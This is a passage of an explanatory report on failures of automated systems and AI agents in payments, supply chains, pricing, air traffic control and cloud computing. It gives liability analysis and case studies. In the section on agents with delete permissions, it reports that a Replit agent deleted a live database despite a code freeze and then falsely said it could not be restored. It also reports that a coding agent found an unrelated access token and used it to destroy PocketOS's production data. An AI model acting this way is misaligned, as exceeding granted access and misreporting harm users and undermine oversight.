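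US investor protection doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad trades. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. If an agent turns $20,000 of savings into shares that fall to $5,000, the shares are still in the account, so the customer has nothing to claim. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, but Finder found no public reply.

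### Authorised and unauthorised payments in law

US law limits what a contract can decide, because banks cannot make consumers sign away their rights over electronic payments. Aguilar (2024), in *Regulation E*, quotes the main rule's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit. A customer who reports such a transfer within two business days generally loses at most $50. The classification can therefore determine whether a customer loses $50 or the full amount of a mistaken $5,000 transfer.

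The customer probably bears the loss from most agents' mistakes. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), when a consumer gives an agent login details to make payments, the law presumes that its transfers are authorised, even those that go beyond what the consumer intended. Treating the agent as a mere tool doesn't help the customer either, because a transfer made with the customer's own tool looks like one made by the customer. The position changes once the customer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Switching the agent off without telling the bank may not be enough.

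Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if the person making it has actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when outsiders could reasonably believe that permission was given. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But cardholders have separate rights to dispute purchases, which is one reason a card is safer for an agent to use than a bank transfer.

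Wire transfers, often used for house purchases and other large payments, give customers less protection. Orrick's *Managing Fraud Risk in Consumer Wires* (2025) explains that under state commercial law a bank can usually avoid compensating a fraud victim if the payment order was legally "effective". That depends largely on whether the bank followed an agreed security procedure. If an agent passed the same procedure with its owner's credentials, the bank could probably avoid compensating the owner too.

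Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the customer consented to the payment. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A customer who gave an agent their password has probably consented to its ordinary payments. It is less certain that this consent covers a payment far outside the customer's instructions, and the bank could argue that sharing the password was itself grossly negligent.

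If a payment order gives the wrong account number, a bank that pays that account has carried out the order correctly and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of scams that trick people into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. That scheme covers only fraud, so a customer whose agent pays the wrong person by mistake may not get the money back.

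What the recipient knew can also affect who bears the loss. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Someone who asks for $300 and receives a vastly larger sum would have trouble denying that they should have realised this. But a gift isn't a contract, and the model law binds no one until a country adopts it.

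Courts may set a high bar for proving that a party knew of a mistake. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades with the firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2. Because the trading program could not know anything, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known when writing it. It found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake. That approach is harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose programmer may not have had any trade in mind.

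### Who should pay

The customer chose the agent, gave it the task and decided what it could reach. Banks can't see what the customer typed, so a duty to refund mistakes would expose them to false claims. Someone who regretted buying a $3,000 sofa could blame the agent, and the bank couldn't easily disprove it. Refunds would also give people less reason to check what their agents do. National Law Review notes that an agent that logs in with a password has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record. A customer who lets an agent log in this way has therefore made the dispute hard to settle.

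These arguments are strongest for a bank that never agreed to deal with the agent, but they do much less to excuse the company that sold it. Customers can't inspect a model or learn how often it makes duplicate payments, but its maker can test for that. Reed and colleagues propose that when firms use AI, responsibility should depend on each party's contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent harm, with the user still primarily responsible. The advocacy group Better Markets similarly favours joint liability across the supply chain because it gives each supplier a reason to monitor its own part.

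Better Markets also cites a case in which Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The tribunal rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Holding whoever deploys an AI system responsible for it works well in that case, because the airline put the chatbot in front of a customer. With a personal payment agent, the same principle could make the customer responsible, because the customer might count as the one deploying it.

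Shared liability looks affordable if mistakes are rare. In a hypothetical case where one payment in 10,000 goes wrong and the average unrecovered loss is $300, the cost is three cents per payment. An agent's maker can add that to its price, while a customer who loses a month's rent can't spread the loss. A small fixed share for the customer, like the $50 under Regulation E, would still give them some reason to check payments. The losses would be harder to absorb if a bad update caused the same mistake for a million customers on one day.

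British law already has a model for deciding who bears the loss. When someone uses a licensed outside app to start a bank payment and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the app's operator if the operator was responsible. Extending this model to agents' mistakes would mean treating some payments as errors even though the customer nominally allowed them.

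It would also require evidence of what went wrong. A maker should be responsible if its agent invents an account number, and a customer should be responsible for an instruction that any human assistant would have misread. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of both the instruction and the agent's action. The bank has no such record when a customer shares a password with the agent. Robinhood's support staff can already compare a customer's request with what the agent did, although the firm's terms leave the loss with the customer in both cases.

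## Ordering, pricing and dispatch systems in supply chains and transport

A mistaken order for goods causes harm more slowly than a mistaken payment, but it can be just as hard to reverse. Suppose a shop's program overestimates umbrella sales and orders 1,000 too many. The wholesaler's program treats the order as a sign of rising demand and orders extra from the factory, which buys more cloth. The shop then stops ordering until it has sold its surplus, and the factory is left with umbrellas nobody wants. If the first forecast is too low, the same process leaves shelves empty. The wholesaler and the factory see only ordinary orders, so only the shop could have caught the error in its forecast.

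### Why orders swing more than sales

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders varied considerably and wholesalers' orders varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect. Chen, Drezner and colleagues list five causes in *The Bullwhip Effect*: forecasting, delivery times, ordering in batches, price promotions and expected shortages. Forecasting and delivery times are enough by themselves to produce the effect.

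Suppose a shop usually sells 100 crates of a drink a week. Its ordering program averages sales over the last five weeks and aims to have enough stock, including crates on the way, to cover the two weeks between ordering and delivery. If the shop sells 150 crates one week, the average rises by 10 and the stock target by 20. The program orders 150 crates to replace those sold and 20 more to reach the new target, 170 in all. Five weeks later that week drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the program orders only 80. A single 50-crate rise in sales therefore leads to one order 70 crates above normal and a later one 20 below.

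Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, gave a lower bound for this amplification. When each week's sales are independent of the others, it is:

Variance of orders / variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The example gives the same answer, because 70² + 20² = 5,300, or 2.12 times 50². The standard deviation of orders is therefore at least 46% larger than that of sales.

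Besides independent sales, the formula assumes that:

- The lead time is fixed.
- The shop uses a simple moving average and orders up to its new target every week.
- The shop can return surplus goods free of charge, so an order can be negative.

The bound is exact if the target is just a multiple of average sales, as in the example. If the shop also adjusts a safety stock based on its recent forecasting errors, orders may vary more. The amplification is smaller when one week's sales are positively correlated with the next.

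Averaging over ten weeks instead of five lowers the bound to 1.48, but the program takes longer to respond to a real change in demand. With the five-week average, doubling the lead time to four weeks raises the bound to 3.88. A shop that never changed its target would order what it had sold and cause no amplification.

The swings in orders grow along the chain. If a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory all follow the shop's rule, and each sees only the orders it receives, the variance of their own orders is about 5, 14 and 38 times that of the shop's sales. The last figure depends on the assumption of free returns, which is unrealistic for the factory. After that one busy week, the factory's rule would at some point produce an order of about minus 120 crates, whereas a real factory would cut production to zero. As in the flash crash, every program has followed a reasonable rule and none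 has malfunctioned.

### Language models play the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with a simulation called the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much to order. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time. They can't talk to each other, shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

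In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with language-model agents. They ran each model through the same 25-week game 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
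|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' on average, which implies a student average of about 5,900. Its worst run therefore cost nearly 50% more than the student average, and a firm that tried the agent only a few times could easily miss such a run. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 also broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

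Customers, rules and instructions were identical in every run, so the differences between runs came from the agents. With Qwen, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the distributor's and factory's varied widely, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. Orders still varied when customers bought exactly four units every week. In what Long and colleagues call "agent bullwhip", the supply chain amplifies the agents' own inconsistency, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect amplifies changes in demand.

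To make the model's orders more consistent, Long and colleagues asked it for 10 and 100 answers per decision and used the most common one, but this didn't help. They attribute this to systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or failing to count goods already on the way. Using the most common answer can cancel random noise, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

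A fixed spending limit worked better. It stops an agent that runs out of stock from overreacting with a huge order. The limit cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, but only 3% for Qwen. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week also helped all the models. But the more advanced models did worse with five weeks of sales history and an analysis of volatility added than with the current week's figure alone.

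Extra training brought the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen play simulated games in all four roles and rewarded decisions that led to lower costs. This cut the average cost by 40% and the cost of the worst run by more than half. However, the training combined all four firms' experience in one shared model. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme ones still occurred. Independent companies are unlikely to pool their data in a shared model, but any of them can set a budget.

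Skill at one kind of ordering may not carry over to another. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on several inventory tasks, including the newsvendor problem, in which a seller places a single order before knowing demand. If a newspaper costs $1, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day, the seller should order more than average demand, because a missed sale loses $3 and a leftover newspaper only $1. People tend to order too close to the average. If average demand is 100 and the best order is 130, they might order 115. Most of the models showed similar biases. The few that overcame them, including GPT-4.1, still had disappointing results on the bullwhip effect.

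### Nike's planning software, 2000–2001

In 2000 Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to predict demand and plan factory orders. Nike had to customise it heavily to work with older systems, according to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*. A single entry could take a minute, and the software often crashed under the tens of millions of product numbers Nike used. It ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks, so planners could no longer check what they had asked each factory to make.

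People at Nike added to the errors by entering some orders in both the old and the new system, which created duplicates, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. Other orders went missing, and Nike had to make those shoes at the last minute and send them by air.

Nike produced 5 million pairs of spring shoes that it had no orders for, while popular models such as the Air Force One ran short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*. In February 2001 Nike warned that the problems had reduced quarterly shoe sales by $80 million to $100 million. Its shares fell 19%, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported. Profit for the quarter was $97 million, at least $48 million below forecast, according to Baseline.

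Nike said it had fixed the software by the autumn of 2000, months before that warning. But it still had to sell the shoes already made, which it expected to take six to nine months. For a supply chain, time to correction therefore has to include the time needed to clear the surplus or make up the shortage.

The sales figure comes from Nike, which had reason to blame its supplier for a bad quarter. i2's chief executive said Nike hadn't followed the company's advice, but accepted part of the blame because i2's engineers had run the installation. Nike relied on retailers committing to orders far in advance, as CIO points out, so it could have caught the surplus earlier by comparing what it was asking factories to make with what shops had agreed to buy. Knight Capital lacked the same kind of check on the orders leaving its router.

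### Prices that lose money

A pricing error can do harm sooner, because customers can buy as soon as the wrong price appears. On the evening of 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts sellers' prices on Amazon to match competitors, cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny. The fault lasted about an hour. Each seller had set a minimum price as a safeguard, but the software went below it, according to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*.

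Customers rushed to buy. The owner of Go2Games, a video-game retailer, told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Another seller claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours (EcommerceBytes, *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*). Both figures were early ones from the sellers themselves. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of purchases (Engadget, *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny*, 2014), so most sellers probably lost much less than the value of their orders.

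Shipping made a sale hard to reverse, much as settlement does for a payment. Sellers who packed their own parcels could cancel orders before they shipped, and Amazon promised not to penalise them for it. Once a parcel had left, the seller had to hope the customer would return it. Bold (2014) reported that restoring the old prices took several more hours. Because many businesses used the same tool, one fault hit them all on the same evening. A separate check by Amazon, such as holding any price cut above 90% until the seller confirmed it, would have caught the error whatever its cause, though it would also have delayed some real clearance sales.

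A language-model agent can set a bad price without any software fault. In the first phase of Project Vend, the experiment in which Claude invented a payment account, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge and some baskets of snacks. It was told to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

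Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that ran a shop at a loss after a series of poor decisions. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the agent stocked up on metal cubes and quoted prices without checking what they had cost. Selling them at a loss caused the shop's steepest fall in value. The agent also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks available online for $15. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers, announced that it would end discounts, and was offering them again within days.

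Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the agent largely eliminated loss-making weeks as the business expanded to New York and London in the second phase, which used newer models (first Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5). The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counted these procedures among the most effective changes. The models and the tools changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

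Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite this agent. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which makes one a poor check on the other.

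Some weaknesses remained. Both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop agent also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Many customers were trying to trick the agent, so the shop is weak evidence of how often such mistakes would occur with ordinary customers. The shop's better results also depended on a human, whom the agent still had to consult before buying anything.

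### A safe shutdown that grounded flights

Stopping the program ended the harm in Knight's case, but stopping a system that the public depends on every hour can itself cause harm. On 28 August 2023 a flight-planning system at NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, shut itself down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The shutdown disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people.

The main account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. The system takes flight plans from a European centre, works out which part of each route crosses UK airspace and passes the details to controllers. That morning it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

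The program searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected the first two candidates, which the European centre had added, because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave the UK long before it arrived. It classified the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended.

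The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup could protect against broken hardware, but it repeated the main system's error because it ran the same software.

NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, failed to program the necessary logic, and neither company found the omission in testing. The system had already processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination of circumstances.

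Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 the system handled in a busy hour. Controllers had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed course or speed. NATS therefore restricted departures from 11:00, and by 13:00 it was allowing only 30 flights an hour. It began to ease the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last of them at 18:03.

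The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The specialist on call was at home because it was a public holiday, and needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. Engineers didn't contact Frequentis Comsoft for more than four hours. The company estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes, which was simply to move the plan out of the queue.

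The shutdown protected safety, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure. But the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million. More than 1,500 flights were cancelled, according to Airport Technology, and some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

NATS defended the decision to stop everything. The software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and skipping a plan could cause trouble later because airlines send updates that make sense only alongside the original. The panel still concluded that the system should have been able to set a faulty plan aside. This seems right, since staff could easily have entered one rejected plan by hand. A limit on rejections would have addressed NATS's concern, with the system treating, say, five in an hour as a sign of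 a wider fault and shutting down. Frequentis Comsoft also agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed not to pass the backup a plan that had already stopped the main system.

Standby staff would have been a much more expensive remedy. NATS estimated that replacing 80% of the system's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff could prevent the entire loss from such a failure, they would be worth the cost only if one happened at least once every seven to nine years. They couldn't have prevented all of it, and NATS expected so much manual entry to introduce more errors, so the panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified. The panel did recommend having skilled engineers on site at busy times to shorten the time between a safe stop and a restart.

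## Failures in shared computing services and how they reach the public

The flight-planning failure of 2023 began in a system that served one organisation. Many banks, shops and airlines instead rent their computing from a cloud provider, a company that runs large data centres and sells their capacity. The biggest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), holds roughly 30% of the world market, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour*. When AWS fails, unrelated businesses can stop working at the same time.

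### Why separate businesses fail together

Renting computers from a cloud provider often makes sense for each business considered on its own. Suppose two banks run their own computers, and each is out of service 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If both move to a provider that is out of service only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, each bank has a tenth of the downtime it had before.

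A customer who carries a card from each bank, in case one stops working, is worse off in one respect. Before the move, if the banks' failures were independent, both cards would fail together for about 32 seconds a year. After the move, they fail together for the full 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long.

Some businesses depend on a cloud provider without dealing with it directly. A shop may run its own tills but buy payroll services from a firm that rents all its computing from AWS. Coyer and Alafriz (2025) report in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that companies increasingly rely on outside suppliers for essential work such as payroll and security, and that contracts and insurance give them little relief in a widespread outage. Small firms have hardly any power to negotiate better terms.

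Language-model agents make firms dependent on another shared supplier, the model provider. Reed and colleagues warn that critical functions rest on a few cloud and model providers, which creates a single point of failure. If fifty firms run their agents on one company's model and it goes offline, all fifty lose their agents at once, possibly halfway through a task. EU rules on digital resilience in finance already treat technology suppliers as critical infrastructure, and Reed and colleagues expected Britain to bring major AI providers under a similar regime by the end of 2026. They found much more limited protections for firms outside finance that hand personal data to such suppliers.

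### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to automatic programs that maintained records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find each other by translating names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other AWS services rely on, has hundreds of thousands of these records. They need frequent updates as machines break and new ones arrive, so AWS automated the job.

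One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October two of them, A and B, collided in northern Virginia:

1. A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
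2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. B quickly applied one of them to every address and started deleting plans much older than its own.
3. A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced B's plan with its old one. Its only check dated from before the delay.
4. B's clean-up deleted A's old plan. Because that plan was now in use, the address record became empty.

Programs looking for DynamoDB in northern Virginia could no longer find its address. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

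Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. AWS had added the extra copies for reliability, but they made the collision possible, much as Perrow argued that a fix for one danger can create another. A would probably have done no harm if it had repeated its check at the moment of writing. The Planner and Enactor were software agents that followed fixed rules.

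### Twelve more hours after the repair

The record went empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. The original fault therefore lasted for only about 18% of the 14.5-hour event.

Much of the remaining delay came from programs working through a backlog. AWS rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers, and a management program has to check in with each server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they began to lapse during the outage. Virtual machines already running kept working, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a server whose check had lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the program had to re-establish contact with so many servers that its requests expired before it could complete them.

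Suppose such a program handles 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 400, but if 10,000 are waiting, it reaches most of them too late. Each expired request rejoins the queue, so the program stays fully busy and completes almost nothing. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. they had restored contact with every server.

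New virtual machines could start again, but many had no working network connection because of a backlog of network settings. A program that tests equipment and removes anything faulty then began removing healthy machines that failed its tests and restoring them when they passed the next one. These repeated changes overloaded the program, and the resulting delays caused it to remove even more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, which ended the connection errors.

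Afterwards, AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity these automatic removals can take out of service. Such a limit reduces the damage even before anyone knows the cause, as Knight Capital's position limit would have done if the firm had connected it to its router.

AWS divides its data centres into regions, partly so that a fault in one leaves the others working. During the outage in northern Virginia, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But some customers in other regions couldn't sign in or query their databases, because those functions relied on AWS's identity systems in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure there, in September 2015, that also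 spread to other services.

On 29 October 2025, nine days after the AWS outage, an accidental configuration change at Microsoft caused widespread problems in the network that delivers many companies' websites and applications, according to Actuarial Review.

### What the outage cost

Published estimates of the outage's cost differ mainly because they count different things. Parametrix, which monitors more than 7,000 cloud services and sells insurance against outages, estimated in *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. According to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025), the company's monitoring showed a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes that hit most customers in the region, followed by 7.5 hours of patchier disruption.

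The analytics firm CyberCube estimated only what insurers would have to pay for the AWS outage, which it put at between $38 million and $581 million worldwide. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gives the likely figure as about $40 million. According to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*, CyberCube's own model of insurers' portfolios suggested that the outage had hit more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all.

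Insured losses can be small even when businesses lose a lot. Coyer and Alafriz note that policies often include a waiting period, so a policy that covers stoppages only after the first eight hours pays nothing to a shop that reopens after seven. In a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, cited by Zywave (2025), 38% were running again within five hours. The worst phase also fell at night in the United States, and the same fault at noon might have cost much more.

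A third figure, from the design agency Tenscope, deserves little weight. Tenscope estimated that Amazon alone may have lost $72.8 million an hour, according to the Express Tribune. Over a full year that comes to about $638 billion, Amazon's entire revenue in 2024. Tenscope seems to have divided annual revenue by the number of hours in a year, as if every Amazon sale had stopped and no customer had come back later to buy.

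Parametrix's estimate is the most useful of these for measuring the cost to business, though Parametrix sells outage insurance and so has some incentive to produce a high figure.

### Agents with permission to delete

Language-model agents can also damage live systems, and people often give them broader credentials than the job requires.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze that barred the agent from changing anything. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

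The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing blocked the deletion. The agent was working on software under development, but it also had permission to alter the production database, the one in live use. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, and he recovered the data himself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one of real data loss, but the loss was temporary.

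Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge an agent's claim about what it had destroyed.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted live data at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The deletion had consequences outside the company. PocketOS's founder was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway,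 the company that hosted the database, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Jer Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He complained that Railway gave customers no way to restrict such tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both agree that the token gave access to far more than the task needed.

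Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion sent through its programming interface took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that the deletion was permanent.

The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the volume, so the company restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from card payments, calendars and emails.

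Railway, which also keeps off-site copies for disasters, later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss. The data still came back too late to help that Saturday's customers.

Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion. This gives people two days to notice and undo a mistaken deletion, which lowers its severity in Nagaraj and Lee's terms.

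The agents in both cases wrote confessions that listed the rules they had broken. Crane treated his agent's confession as proof of what went wrong. A model's account of its own actions may be untrue, so the recorded commands and permissions are better evidence.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

Amazon disputes a similar report about its coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to Reuters, the newspaper said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reported that the newspaper's sources were four Amazon employees.

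Amazon blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions. Storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

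The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why an agent would choose it, and Amazon didn't discuss that choice in its published reply. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same interruption. It said only that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, which doesn't settle whether an agent is more likely to cause one.

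Amazon sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't settle how much the agent contributed. Amazon and the sources also disagree about a second outage, which Amazon says had no effect on AWS. After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring a colleague to review access to live systems, which would help against mistakes by either engineers or agents.

### From a failed server to a missed rent payment

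Estimates of business losses leave out most of what an outage costs households, and those costs often depend on deadlines. If a payroll provider goes down for six hours on a Thursday and misses the bank's cut-off for Friday's wages, the money arrives on Monday, three days late. A worker with savings may hardly notice. But if a worker has $50 in the account and $900 of rent due on Friday, the rent payment fails, the landlord charges a late fee, and the family has $50 for food until Monday.

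Card payments can fail within seconds of an outage, because the shop's terminal usually needs an immediate response from the customer's bank. Some terminals can approve small purchases without one, but others decline the card. People who carry cash can still buy petrol or medicine if the shop's own systems work, but those who rely on a phone and one bank may be unable to.

During the AWS outage, people couldn't send money through the payment app Venmo or order groceries through Instacart, and 11 million people reported problems, according to McGraw Hill's *When Amazon's Computers Crashed, Much of the Internet Went With It* (2025). The outage also made it harder to get help, because many companies run their call centres on an AWS service called Amazon Connect. AWS acknowledges that callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, so a household with a failed payment could find that the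 company's phone line had failed for the same reason. AWS's own customers couldn't open support cases with it for almost three hours.

The most disruptive recent example began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

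Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for some 1.3 million passengers. Hospitals in several countries postponed appointments and operations. Many family doctors in England lost access to their booking and records systems, so patients had to wait for prescriptions and test results.

The Express Tribune cites a figure of $5.4 billion for losses at Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. That is roughly eight to eleven times Parametrix's estimate for the AWS outage, although the two figures cover different groups of companies. The slow manual repair probably explains part of the difference.

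A computer failure at a bank can disrupt households for months. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5.2 million customers to a new computer system over a single weekend. The data arrived intact, but the system malfunctioned, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Some couldn't pay bills or see whether their wages had arrived. TSB did not return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation.

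Neither the CrowdStrike nor the TSB failure resulted from an agent's decision. CrowdStrike released a faulty update that its tests should have caught, and TSB's management chose to move all its customers at once. The two cases are evidence of how technical failures reach the public, not of how often agents cause them. But an agent with permission to release updates or change a bank's live systems could start the same chain of events, and the harm to people waiting for their wages would be the same.

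## How these accidents differ from failures of autonomous weapons

A computing outage can endanger people by cutting them off from medicine or money, but a weapon can kill the wrong person in seconds. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines an accident with such a weapon as one that harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place nobody intended. Some of the best-documented cases involve largely automated air defences with human crews.

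### What limits a weapon's mistakes

The damage a weapon can do depends on its armament, rate of fire, ammunition and range, and on how long people need to stop it. Scharre also includes the number of identical weapons in use, because copies of the same software are likely to share any flaw.

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons to separate these variables, supposing that the same fault makes each one mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to call it back. However, it can destroy only one target because it destroys itself in the attack.

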